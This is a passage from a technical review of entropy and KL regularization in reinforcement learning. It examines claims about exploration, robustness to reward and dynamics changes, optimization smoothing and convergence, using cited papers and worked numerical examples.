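The ordinary bonus makes almost no difference at this weight, while the restricted one adds a small but consistent 0.8 to 2.9 points. KL-Cov's developers report larger gains in *Recipe*, part of the documentation for the training library verl, where their method beat GRPO by 2.0 percent on average with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 percent with a 32-billion-parameter one. A blanket entropy bonus isn't necessarily a mistake, though. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites strong results both with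 and without one.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) explains why average entropy is a poor guide. The entropy of a model's answers to a question is the sum of three parts: the uncertainty over whether the answer is right, the variety among right answers, and the variety among wrong ones, with each variety weighted by how often that kind of answer occurs. Entropy can therefore fall more when a model improves than when it only loses variety among its right answers. Suppose a model is right half the time, spreads its right answers evenly over 4 methods, and spreads its wrong answers evenly over 64 mistakes. Its entropy is 3.47 nats. If training makes it right 90 percent of the time, with the same spread of methods and mistakes, the entropy falls to 1.99. If it is still right only half the time but now uses a single method, the entropy falls only to 2.77.

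Among models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained using six algorithms, the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, and its models still solved 61 and 71 percent of 500 mathematics problems. Entropy per token was higher in wrong answers than in right ones for all 12 trained models, so a bonus that preserves entropy may mostly preserve mistakes. Each setup was run only once, so the exact rankings may be partly chance.

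Their results also partly support the worry about lost exploration. In every model where they could measure the range of correct methods used, that range was narrower after training. A fall in average token entropy isn't enough to show this loss, because entropy also falls when a model stops making mistakes.

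## Testing the claim that entropy regularization makes policies robust

A robust policy still works when the world differs from the one where the agent learned it. A reward may turn out lower than expected, an action may have a different effect, or a sensor may become noisy. The information cost gives an exact guarantee against certain changes in rewards. The evidence that it also protects against changed dynamics, which matter more for most robots, is mainly experimental.

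### An adversary who changes the rewards

Consider a single decision with rewards r(a), a policy π and a reference policy ρ. After the agent has chosen π, an adversary subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action. A negative Δ(a) raises the reward. The adversary must respect one constraint:

Σ ρ(a) exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1

The most the adversary can take from the agent is α KL(π‖ρ). To prove this, let q(a) = ρ(a) exp(Δ(a)/α). The constraint means that the values of q sum to at most one, and Δ(a) equals α ln(q(a)/ρ(a)). The agent's expected loss is therefore

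Σ π(a) Δ(a) = α KL(π‖ρ) − α Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/q(a))

The last sum is never negative, and it is zero when q = π. The adversary's best choice is then

Δ(a) = α ln(π(a)/ρ(a))

Since this takes exactly α KL(π‖ρ), the free energy of a policy is its expected reward in the worst case that the constraint allows.

This is a slightly different form of Ortega and Lee's imaginary adversary. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) turns that adversary's exponential penalty into the constraint above, which defines a set of reward functions for which the guarantee holds.

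For the Boltzmann policy, α ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) equals r(a) − V, where V is the soft value. The adversary therefore raises or lowers every reward to V, which makes all actions equally good. Ortega and Lee point out that this is a known property of a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy leaves the other indifferent among the options they use.

### A choice between two arms

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) illustrate reward robustness with a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two options. The first arm has a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 1. The table uses α = 1 and a uniform reference.

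| Policy | Probability of first arm | Expected reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Boltzmann policy | 0.73 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| More decisive | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.53 |
| Greedy | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.31 |

The adversary lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62 against the Boltzmann policy, making both 1.62. It can lower the first reward by almost ln 2 ≈ 0.69 against the greedy policy, but only by raising the second without limit. In its worst case, the greedy agent therefore ignores an arm whose reward has become enormous.

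The soft agent gets 0.27 less reward in the ordinary case and 0.31 more in the worst case. This trade-off is worthwhile only if real disturbances resemble the adversary's.

### Disturbances outside the set

Because the exponential function is convex, the constraint implies that the average of Δ under the reference policy is at most zero, so the adversary cannot lower the average reward the agent would get by following that policy. In the bandit, any loss on one arm must come with at least as large a gain on the other.

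Many ordinary disturbances are not like this. Suppose the first arm's reward falls from 2 to 1.5 while the second's stays at 1. The soft agent then earns 1.37, below its supposed floor of 1.62, and the greedy agent earns 1.50. For any pair of rewards, the difference between the soft agent's earnings and the greedy agent's is 0.27 times the second arm's reward minus the first's, so the soft agent does better only if the disturbance makes the second arm's reward the larger one. If the first arm breaks and gives nothing, the soft agent still earns 0.27 and the greedy agent earns zero.

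The constraint also limits how far any one reward can fall. With a uniform reference, the limit is α ln|A|, which is 0.69 here, so the set excludes the case where the first arm breaks, no matter how much the second arm's reward rises.

A higher α enlarges the set of reward changes the adversary can make. As α approaches zero, the adversary can only raise rewards. As α grows without limit, it can make any change that doesn't lower the average reward under the reference policy. In that limit the agent follows the reference policy, so the guarantee covers many reward changes but is of little use.

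### Many steps, and the constant again

In a sequential problem the same argument applies in every state, with Q-values in place of rewards. For the cleaning robot at α = 1, the adversary cuts the reward for staying on the floor from 3 to 2.32 and raises the reward for returning to the dock from 0 to 3.53. Brekelmans and colleagues find the same pattern in a grid world with a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and a penalty of 1 for stepping into water. In the cell next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for the right move and raises the reward for turning toward the water.

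The guarantee also depends on the form of the objective. In the entropy form, the constraint has no reference policy and becomes Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1. Every Δ(a) must then be zero or negative, so the adversary can only raise rewards. Eysenbach and Levine use the entropy form and conclude, surprisingly, that a higher temperature shrinks the set of rewards against which the policy is robust.

Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this to the constant α ln|A|. In the bandit, the entropy-form value is 2.31, which is higher than either reward, so it could be a worst case only if the adversary had raised the rewards. Subtracting the constant gives the KL form, which puts the original rewards back in the adversary's set and makes the set grow with α. The policy behaves the same way under a given disturbance in either form, but only the KL form sensibly describes its robustness.

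### Starting from the uncertainty

A more natural way to seek robustness is to start with the disturbances and ask which policy has the best worst case. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) do this in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. They prove that if only the rewards are uncertain, the robust problem is equivalent to an ordinary one with a penalty on the policy, and the set of possible rewards determines the penalty. If the rewards in a state can lie anywhere within a distance κ of their estimates, the penalty is κ times the length of the vector of action probabilities.

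Suppose the designer of the bandit knows only that the true pair of rewards lies within a distance κ = 0.5 of (2, 1). The greedy policy then earns at least 1.50, the Boltzmann policy 1.34 and the coin toss 1.15. No policy has a better worst case than the greedy one. Randomizing improves the worst case only if κ exceeds 1, the gap between the arms, so uncertainty about rewards doesn't by itself call for a random policy.

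Derman and colleagues must let the set of disturbances depend on the policy to recover the information cost. At α = 1, each action's reward can fall by at most ln(π(a)/ρ(a)), so the reward must rise for any action that the policy uses less often than the reference does. The set that Brekelmans and colleagues use contains this one and is the same for every policy, which makes it the more useful description.

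Derman and colleagues show that uncertain transitions add a second penalty, which grows with the values of the states the agent might reach. The information cost depends only on the policy, so it cannot reproduce this penalty. The paper concludes that policy regularization "accounts for reward uncertainty only", and its later version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), repeats the point. On a 5 × 5 grid, evaluating a policy with both penalties took 0.02 seconds and gave the same values as solving the robust problem directly, which took 54.8 seconds. The comparison measures speed, so it doesn't show how such policies cope with real disturbances.

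The lift from the delivery robot's problem shows what is missing. Suppose the lift drops the robot at a random door, and an adversary can shift the door probabilities from p to another distribution at a price of λ per nat of KL divergence. The floor is then worth

−λ ln Σ p(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ)

This is the soft-value formula with its sign reversed, and it gives a soft minimum. With λ = 1 and doors worth 2 and 0, the floor is worth 0.57 instead of 1. An entropy-regularized agent still values the floor at 1. Grau-Moya and colleagues add a separate term for transitions, which lowers this value when set toward the worst case.

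*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) builds caution directly into training because policies often fail when the dynamics differ from those they were trained on. The method limits an adversary by a divergence bound, and an adversarial network approximates the matching temperature and steers the simulation toward bad outcomes. The method also samples training environments from a collection of models, using Boltzmann weights that favor those in which the current policy does badly. Kim and Sreenath report better results than earlier robust methods, including under dynamics outside the training range. The temperature and Boltzmann weights here apply to the environment, whereas in soft actor-critic they apply to the agent's actions.

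### A guarantee for changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine do prove a guarantee for changed dynamics, but under restrictive conditions. All rewards must be positive, episodes last T steps, and α = 1. The agent must also train on a different, pessimistic reward:

r̄ = (1/T) ln r + entropy of the next state

The entropy of the next state measures how random the environment is after an action. If this entropy is the same for every state and action, the agent can ignore it. Otherwise, the designer needs a model of the dynamics to compute it.

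The proof has three steps. It first writes the return under the new dynamics as an average over training episodes, weighting each by how much more or less likely the new dynamics make it. Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality, which bounds the logarithm of an average from below by the average of the logarithms, turns the change in dynamics into a change in reward. The argument about adversarial rewards then produces the policy's entropy. The result is a lower bound:

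worst-case return ≥ T exp(J̄ − ε)

Here J̄ is the expected sum of pessimistic rewards and policy entropies in the training environment, and ε is the adversary's budget for changing the dynamics.

The printed theorem leaves out the −ε, but a small example shows that the term is necessary. Suppose a ten-step episode has one state and four actions, each with a reward of 1. The return is always 10. The soft agent chooses at random, so J̄ = 10 ln 4, and the printed bound would guarantee a return of about 10 million. The budget is also 10 ln 4, and subtracting it gives exactly 10. The omission doesn't change which policy maximizes the bound for a fixed budget, but it does change how the bound should be read. Eysenbach and Levine also show that, for discrete actions, the budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy, and infer that more entropy means more robustness. But each extra nat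 of budget divides the guaranteed return by e, so the guarantee weakens as the set of disturbances grows.

The adversary's budget limits a measure of how rare it makes transitions that were likely in training, averaged over the states that the policy visits. Different policies therefore face different sets of allowed dynamics, and a change in a state that the agent rarely visits uses up little of the budget. Eysenbach and Levine work through an example in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and action plus Gaussian noise. In this example, the measure is infinite unless the adversary increases the variance of the noise, so the set excludes a steady push that leaves the noise unchanged, such as a constant wind. They acknowledge that their set differs from the ones that robust control normally uses, and that the method may not be robust in the usual sense. Derman and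 colleagues call the duality weak for similar reasons, and add that the analysis treats changes in rewards and in dynamics separately.

The most important limitation is that the theorem's guarantee applies to a different reward from the one used in training. If an agent trains on r in the usual way, the theorem guarantees its performance on the reward whose pessimistic version is r, which is exp(T r) when transitions are deterministic. Few designers want a guarantee about that reward, because in an episode of T = 100 steps it makes an action with a training reward of 1.1 worth about 22,000 times as much as one with a training reward of 1.0.

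Training on the pessimistic reward gives a guarantee for r itself, but the resulting policy may not be very useful. With deterministic transitions, the agent follows each possible sequence of actions with a probability proportional to the geometric mean of its rewards. A sequence that earns twice the reward of a poor one at every step is therefore only twice as likely, and there are usually far more poor sequences than good ones.

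### Experiments on changed tasks

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments are more encouraging than their theorem. They trained soft and standard agents, then changed the task without training the agents further.

| Task | Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark control tasks | Different masses | With a large α, at least competitive with two purpose-built robust methods |
| Pushing a puck | Three new blocks, each 3 cm wide | The soft agent often went around them, and the standard agent almost always hit them |
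| Pushing a puck | A sudden displacement of the puck at step 20 | Only the agent with the largest α coped with larger displacements |
| Pressing a button | The button appears nearer or farther away | The soft agent was more robust |
| Inserting a peg | The hole moves in the worst possible direction | Only the soft agent succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm |

Results in the mass test are averages over 30 episodes for each of five random seeds. A standard algorithm kept up with the rival methods, which is notable because those methods train against a second player that perturbs the agent's actions or the dynamics. In the peg task, an optimization algorithm searched for the worst hole position for each policy. Both agents succeeded almost every time when the hole shifted slightly, and neither succeeded when it shifted more than 2 cm.

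Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness appeared only with relatively large values of α. The values that counted as large depended on the scale of the rewards, and ranged from 0.01 for the blocks to 10 for the button. In the test with the displaced puck, all the agents did well until the disturbance, so a designer who tuned α on the original task would have had no reason to choose the highest value. Automatic tuning doesn't choose α for robustness either.

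The results fit the explanation that the soft agent had learned several ways to do each task, and some still worked after the change. This helps most against a disturbance that targets the agent's usual method. Suppose there are two equally good routes and one is blocked. An agent that always takes the same route succeeds half the time if the blocked route is chosen at random, and never if an adversary chooses it. An agent that picks a route at random succeeds half the time in both cases, so randomness raises the worst case in this example and leaves the average unchanged. The blocks in the puck task stood roughly across the middle of the direct path, where an agent with a single route was likely to run into them.

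The result with the displaced puck probably has another explanation. A policy that varied its actions in training has encountered more puck positions, so it may recover better. This benefit would come from broader experience, and a policy without an entropy term might get it from varied training data. The experiments don't separate the two effects.

Entropy regularization makes a policy more robust than adding noise to a standard policy does, at least on a navigation task with costly regions to avoid. After Eysenbach and Levine added an L-shaped obstacle, the standard agent always hit it. Gaussian noise let the agent get around the obstacle, but only by straying into the costly regions. The maximum-entropy agent kept its entropy low near those regions and raised it later, and it often avoided both the regions and the obstacle.

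A further experiment tested adversarial rewards on four simulated robots, with α = 0.2 and five seeds. All the methods could collect the ordinary reward, but only the soft agent did well on the worst-case reward. The worst-case reward, r − ln π(a|s), is the ordinary reward plus an entropy bonus. The soft agent was trained to maximize this same objective, so its better score is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

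Eysenbach and Levine show that, for a set of rewards chosen by the designer, there is a training reward that makes the soft policy optimal in the worst case. Finding this training reward exactly requires already knowing that policy, so they search for one that gives the best lower bound. On ten bandits with five arms and five possible reward functions each, this method reached 91 percent of the best worst-case reward, compared with 60 percent for a uniform policy and 56 percent for a policy trained on the lowest reward of each arm. Entropy regularization can therefore make a policy robust to a chosen set of rewards, but only after the designer has solved a robust optimization problem to find the training reward.

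### Safety margins and noise

A policy can also be robust in the sense that it avoids danger, regardless of its return. Massiani and colleagues define robustness as staying out of failure states when actions are noisier than they were in training. They explain that the soft agent stays far from the cliff because a safe policy's entropy in any state is at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions. If only one of four actions is safe, the entropy is zero, and if all four are, it can reach 1.39 nats. The entropy bonus therefore favors states where a mistake would do no harm.

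This fits the bounded-rationality reading well. In the KL form, acting safely in a state where only one of four actions is safe requires at least 1.39 nats of information per step, so an agent with a high information cost avoids such states. This avoidance depends on the agent counting future information costs and on some states requiring more information than others. In Au's portfolio problem, by contrast, the entropy bonus leaves the average position unchanged.

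The policy has this protection only when it takes its most probable actions, so the designer has to remove the randomness before using the policy. Massiani and colleagues support the link between entropy and robustness to action noise with experiments but leave a proof to later work. Their analysis also assumes a finite number of states and deterministic transitions. Other methods can produce the same effect without an entropy bonus. In a textbook version of the cliff problem, an agent also keeps away from the edge if it occasionally acts at random and takes those random actions into account when learning the value of its behavior.

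Neither the reward guarantee nor the dynamics theorem covers noisy sensors. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten PPO models at each of five entropy settings to control chaotic systems. They then added Gaussian noise to the observations and measured the relative increase in cost. Using the same algorithm throughout makes the comparison cleaner than one between soft actor-critic and a different method. They report that entropy-regularized policies were more robust, and that measures of the network's complexity, such as the size of its weights, can describe the relationship between entropy regularization and robustness. A network with small weights reacts less to small changes in its input. If this is the mechanism, the entropy term helps by making the learned function smoother.

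Other work finds robustness by taking the opposite approach. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) trains policies whose action sequences are easy to predict and compress. It reports that these policies withstood noise in actions and observations better than the baselines, and attributes this to their having fewer variations that a disturbance could upset. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses similar tests, adding Gaussian noise to observations or actions and scaling the mass of the robot's body after a million training steps. Yu and colleagues found that policies were at least comparably robust with entropy only in the actor's loss, which also suggests that planning for future randomness isn't essential to robustness.

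These results are compatible with the puck experiments because the disturbances differ. Having several routes helps when one is blocked, but a smooth, regular movement may work better than a varied one under small, constant noise. A designer therefore has to know which disturbance to expect before relying on an entropy bonus for protection.

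## Testing the claim that entropy regularization makes optimization easier

An entropy term might also help an agent that already has all the information it needs, by making the learning problem easier to solve. Some researchers say that the term smooths the objective, others that it speeds up convergence, and Fox and colleagues say that it limits the damage from noisy value estimates.

### A smoother objective

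A policy gradient method learns nothing where small changes to the policy leave the return unchanged. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for any command above 0.5 and nothing otherwise. If it always issues the command 0, a slightly larger command also earns nothing, so the gradient is zero. Adding Gaussian noise averages the reward over nearby commands, so the expected reward increases smoothly with the average command. With noise of standard deviation 0.3 around 0, the robot succeeds about 5 percent of the time, and the expected reward rises by about 0.33 per unit increase in the average command. With a standard deviation of 0.1, that slope is only about 0.000015.

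Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested this claim in a 5 × 5 grid world where they could compute the gradient exactly. The agent starts in one corner. One neighboring corner holds a small reward and another a larger one, so always heading for either is a locally optimal policy. Without an entropy bonus, about 25 percent of random starting parameters led to the smaller reward. None did when Ahmed and colleagues added the bonus and reduced it during training.

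To see why, they shifted the parameters a short way in many random directions and measured how the objective changed. Around the policy that collects the smaller reward, the return was almost flat and no direction improved it. With the entropy term, many directions improved the objective. On a straight line between the two solutions, the return fell and then rose again, but this dip disappeared when they combined the bonus with a more random policy. A direction that improves the objective may only raise the entropy, so the better evidence is that every run ended with a good policy after the bonus had shrunk.

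The tests on simulated robots were less direct. They used Gaussian policies with a fixed standard deviation and no entropy bonus, and measured the return with the noise switched off. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its standard deviation, so a bonus would have added a constant to the objective. On Hopper and Walker2d, policies with more noise learned faster and ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of policies with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best learning rate was also 10 times larger at a standard deviation of 1 than at 0.1, apparently because the curvature of the objective fluctuated less during training. On HalfCheetah, more noise sped up learning somewhat, but every setting reached a similar final reward and the curvature hardly changed.

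The smoothing is clear around one poor Hopper solution. Without noise, the objective curved downward along about 85 percent of random directions, as it would near a local maximum. With noise of standard deviation 1, it curved downward along almost none, and a steadily rising path led from the poor solution to a good one. Ahmed and colleagues found such paths for some pairs of solutions on Hopper and Walker2d but for none on HalfCheetah. They note that they would have reached a different conclusion about entropy if they had tested only the first two robots. More noise also takes a robot through more varied states, so these experiments don't fully separate smoothing from exploration.

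### Why learning slows near the optimum

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, turn the claim about speed into a theorem. Their agent has one adjustable number θ(a) for each action and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(θ(a)). For a single decision with expected reward J, the gradient of J with respect to θ(a) is

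π(a) (r(a) − J)

An action with a tiny probability therefore gets tiny updates, even if it is the best one. Mei and colleagues prove that the length of the whole gradient is at least

π(a\*) × (r(a\*) − J)

where a\* is the best action. This is a gradient-domination inequality. It guarantees that the gradient can't vanish while the agent is still losing reward, even though the objective is not concave and gradient methods could in general get stuck on such a surface.

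Each update improves the reward by an amount proportional to the square of the gradient's length. If the remaining loss is δ, the improvement is at least a constant times δ², so progress can slow as δ shrinks. Summing these improvements shows that the loss after t updates is at most a constant divided by t. For K actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and a uniform starting policy, this bound is 5K²/t. Mei and colleagues also prove that the loss can't fall faster than in proportion to 1/t.

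The starting policy can greatly affect how many updates an agent needs. In one example, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 is close to the best policy after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the agent first moves toward the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

With an entropy term, the inequality changes so that the gradient is at least proportional to the square root of the remaining gap in the regularized objective. If the gap is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, so the gradient is still large enough to be useful. Each update removes a fixed fraction of the gap, which therefore shrinks exponentially. This happens because the regularized optimum has finite parameters. Without entropy, the agent approaches an optimum it can never reach, since choosing an action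 with certainty requires infinite differences between the values of θ. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the entropy term as adding curvature and guaranteeing a unique optimal policy.

### The trade-off for one target

The fast convergence is to the regularized optimum, which is close to the best policy for the task only if α is small. But Mei and colleagues guarantee only that each update multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − αη π_min, where η is the step size and π_min is the smallest action probability. Lowering α also lowers π_min, and both changes slow the guaranteed convergence.

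Two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 are enough to see the consequences. Let z be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so that z = 0 means a coin toss. Each update adds

2η π₁π₂ (1 − αz)

to z, and the regularized optimum is at z = 1/α. With η = 0.4, the distance to this optimum eventually halves every 17 updates at α = 0.5, every 650 updates at α = 0.2, and every 190,000 updates at α = 0.1.

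The table gives the approximate number of updates needed to reach an expected reward of 0.99, starting with either equal probabilities for the two actions or a probability of 0.1 percent for the better one. This reward requires z = 4.6, which the regularized optimum reaches only if α is below about 0.22. The table also includes natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient so that rare actions don't get tiny updates. For this problem, it adds η(1 − αz) to z at each update.

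| Method, η = 0.4 | From a coin toss | From the bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient, no entropy | 135 | 1,400 |
| Ordinary gradient, α = 0.1 | 215 | 1,015 |
| Ordinary gradient, α = 0.2 | 675 | 1,265 |
| Ordinary gradient, α = 1 until the actions are equally likely, then no entropy | 135 | 330 |
| Natural gradient, no entropy | 12 | 29 |
| Natural gradient, α = 0.2 | 31 | 41 |

When the agent starts out equally likely to choose either action, the entropy term only slows learning, because 1 − αz is below one whenever the agent prefers the better action. The theorem's exponential rate doesn't help, because the agent reaches the target before the difference in rates matters. When the agent starts out preferring the worse action, the term speeds up learning at first, while z is negative, and slows it later.

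The best schedule for the ordinary gradient uses a strong entropy term early and none later. Mei and colleagues propose this two-stage method and prove that after the first stage the loss falls as 1/t, at a rate that doesn't depend on the starting policy. Their upper bound on the length of the first stage grows in proportion to exp(1/α), which favors a high temperature α in that stage. Because the right time to switch isn't known in advance, they suggest switching when the policy nearly stops changing. They also analyze reducing α gradually, but their proof is incomplete and covers only a single decision. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) describes a way to reduce α so that the policy converges to the task's own optimum.

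The case for entropy is weaker with the natural gradient. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* that the regularized method comes within ε of the regularized optimum after about (1/(ηα)) ln(1/ε) updates, so a small α again slows learning at a fixed step size η. At the largest step size their theorem allows, (1−γ)/α, the method is soft policy iteration and the number of updates no longer depends on α. But Müller and Cayci point out that natural policy gradient also converges exponentially without an entropy term, at a rate that depends on the gap between the best and second-best actions. Cen and colleagues describe PPO as a generalization of the natural gradient, so results for the ordinary gradient may overstate what an entropy term does for PPO.

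### Very long learning times

A guarantee that the error falls as exp(−Ct) is of little use if C is extremely small. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) construct a problem with at most three actions per state on which the ordinary gradient, without entropy, learns very slowly. The number of updates needed to bring the average error down even to 0.07 grows faster than exponentially with the horizon 1/(1−γ). This happens even though the agent has exact gradients, starts from a uniform policy and is equally likely to begin in any state.

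The problem is a chain in which the agent can learn the right action in a state only after learning the right actions earlier in the chain. The learning time for a state is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it. If the first state takes 1,000 updates, the time grows to about 10²³ updates after five such stages. Until the agent has learned the earlier actions, it keeps lowering the probability of the action that will later turn out to be right.

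An entropy term should help, since it stops probabilities from falling indefinitely. Li and colleagues leave open whether it does. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, derive explicit constants for the entropy-regularized case, but their guarantee still depends exponentially on the size of the problem, and they know of no polynomial one. Their result is an upper bound on the learning time, so it doesn't prove that learning must be this slow.

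Replacing the KL penalty with a Tsallis divergence gives a much better guarantee. The Tsallis divergence uses a power in place of the KL divergence's logarithm, so an action's probability can fall as a power of its disadvantage instead of exponentially. In the two-action problem with α = 0.1, the Boltzmann policy gives the worse action a probability of 0.005 percent, while the policy for a Tsallis divergence with a power of one half gives it 1.5 percent. The agent loses more reward at the same α, but its gradients stay larger. If the same divergence both defines the policy and penalizes it, the number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even when the agent has to estimate its gradients.

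### Continuous states and actions

Mei and colleagues' proof requires finitely many states and actions because it relies on a smallest action probability. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves an exponential convergence rate for continuous states and actions. Its policy is proportional to the reference density multiplied by exp(θ·g(s,a)), where g is a fixed list of features of the state and action.

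The proof depends on the information cost to keep the parameters θ bounded. If θ could grow without limit, the gradient might approach zero before the agent reached the optimum. Chen and colleagues choose features for which the information cost goes to infinity as θ grows in any direction that changes the policy. Since learning never lowers the free energy, θ stays within a bounded region, where the gradient-domination inequality holds with a fixed constant.

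This requires that no combination of the features reaches its maximum over a whole range of actions. Sines and cosines satisfy the condition, but piecewise linear functions can violate it because a combination of them may be flat at its highest point. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the policy concentrates on a third of the action range as θ grows, so its information cost never exceeds ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats.

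The theorem also makes several idealized assumptions:

- The features can represent the Q-function of every policy considered, up to an amount that depends only on the state.
- The agent knows the gradient exactly and follows it continuously, without separate steps.
- The action space is bounded and closed, and the reference gives every region of it some probability.

Chen and colleagues concede that the first assumption won't always hold in practice. The rate also depends on the starting parameters, so the theorem can't be used to predict how many updates a real agent would need. In *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtain an exponential rate for another method with continuous actions. The method moves each action toward higher Q-values, then adds Gaussian noise to account for the entropy term. Their analysis allows for errors in the Q-values. In both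 papers, the rate describes convergence to the regularized optimum.

### Noisy estimates and the maximum

So far the agent has had correct or nearly correct values, but Q-learning uses noisy estimates, whose maximum tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and the agent's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. The larger estimate averages 0.56. If fresh errors of this size arise in every state and γ = 0.9, the agent passes each overestimate back to earlier states, and the Q-values end up too high by 0.9 × 0.56/0.1 = 5.1.

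G-learning replaces the maximum with a soft value, which is less sensitive to a chance overestimate of an action's value. The table gives the average soft value for the same two actions under a uniform reference policy.

| α | 0 (maximum) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate; true value 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

A high α undervalues a state in which one action really is better. If the two actions are worth 1 and 0 and the noise is the same, the maximum is too high by 0.20 on average, and the soft value at α = 1 is too low by 0.20. Some temperature between 0 and 1 would make the average error zero, and that temperature falls as the noise shrinks. Fox and colleagues therefore have good reason to lower the weight on the information cost during training. They report that G-learning reduced the bias and, in their examples, converged considerably faster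 than ordinary Q-learning.

These results support a temporary information cost but don't show that a permanent entropy term helps, since an agent with precise estimates has little overestimation left to correct. Soft actor-critic also reduces overestimation by using the smaller of two critics' estimates, so its performance is weak evidence of how much the soft value contributes.

### Averaging past errors

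A KL penalty can reduce noise in another way if the reference is the agent's previous policy. Each round multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by an exponential and renormalizes, as in the repeated fine-tuning rounds described earlier, but here the exponential contains the latest noisy estimate, Q_k.

If the first policy was uniform, the result after k rounds is

π_{k+1}(a) ∝ exp((Q_1(a) + … + Q_k(a))/α)

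The policy therefore depends on the sum of all past estimates, and independent errors in those estimates partly cancel. Nino Vieillard and colleagues analyzed this averaging effect in 2020.

Suppose one action is better by 0.5 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that uses only its latest estimates prefers the wrong action 36 percent of the time. Averaging over 16 rounds reduces this to 8 percent. For two equally good actions, the larger of the two averages exceeds the true value by 0.14 in expectation, compared with 0.56 for single estimates. Averaging doesn't remove an error that recurs in every round, such as one caused by a network too small to represent the values. In a sequential problem, the Q-values also change as the policy improves, so old estimates become outdated.

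A uniform reference weakens this memory. Cen and colleagues' update includes a penalty toward the uniform policy and raises the previous policy to a power below one. For a single decision with η = 0.4 and α = 0.2, that power is 0.92, so every old estimate loses 8 percent of its weight in each round. This limits the averaging but helps the agent forget outdated values.

The two references also lead to different final policies. Bossens and Nitanda (2025) write in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that Cen and colleagues' method converges to the regularized optimum, whereas a method that penalizes departures from the previous policy converges to the best policy for the task. As in the fine-tuning rounds, this penalty limits the size of each step, not the total information the agent uses.

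### Which effects need a uniform reference

Most of these effects don't require an entropy term. In 2019, Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin proved a general theory of regularized decision problems for strongly convex penalties. Labbi and colleagues apply it to penalties such as the Tsallis divergence, measured from any reference policy that gives every action some probability. The Bellman equation keeps its form, but a different smoothed maximum replaces the logarithm of summed exponentials.

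The reduction in overestimation comes from this smoothing. If the penalty on the two equally good actions is the squared distance between the policy and a uniform policy, the average overestimate is 0.24, close to the 0.21 that the information cost gives at α = 1. Any reference, uniform or not, gives a soft value at or below the maximum, although an unsuitable one may undervalue the state.

Averaging the estimates depends on using the previous policy as the reference. The KL divergence makes this especially simple because multiplying exponentials adds the estimates in their exponents. Estimates accumulate similarly under other penalties in the same family, the Bregman divergences, as long as no action's probability reaches zero.

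The exponential convergence rate requires a penalty that keeps the optimal policy from becoming deterministic. Chen and colleagues prove this rate for reference policies that need not be uniform, and Labbi and colleagues' results suggest that entropy is not the best choice of penalty. The smoothing in the robot experiments came from random actions, and Ahmed and colleagues expect the same benefit from any technique that makes the policy more random.

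A uniform reference matters most when the agent starts with a bad policy. In the two-action problem, the entropy term helped because it pulled the agent back toward choosing both actions equally often. If the reference gave the better action a probability of 0.1 percent, the penalty would slow learning from the start, and at α = 0.2 the agent would settle on choosing that action only 13 percent of the time. A reference that already favored the better action would work better than a uniform one, but a uniform reference is a safe choice for a designer who doesn't know which actions are good, at least when there are few actions.

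## Judging whether a uniform reference measures a real resource

A uniform reference can make learning easier without measuring any resource the agent is short of. The bounded-rationality reading requires the agent to use more of some limited resource the further its policy departs from uniform. Researchers usually identify this resource as search effort, memory for which action suits which state, or the capacity of the channel between observation and action.

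### Search effort

The search procedure that Ortega and colleagues simulated lets an agent follow the Boltzmann policy without computing it. The agent draws actions from its reference policy until it accepts one, and it accepts action a with probability

exp((Q(a) − Q_max)/α)

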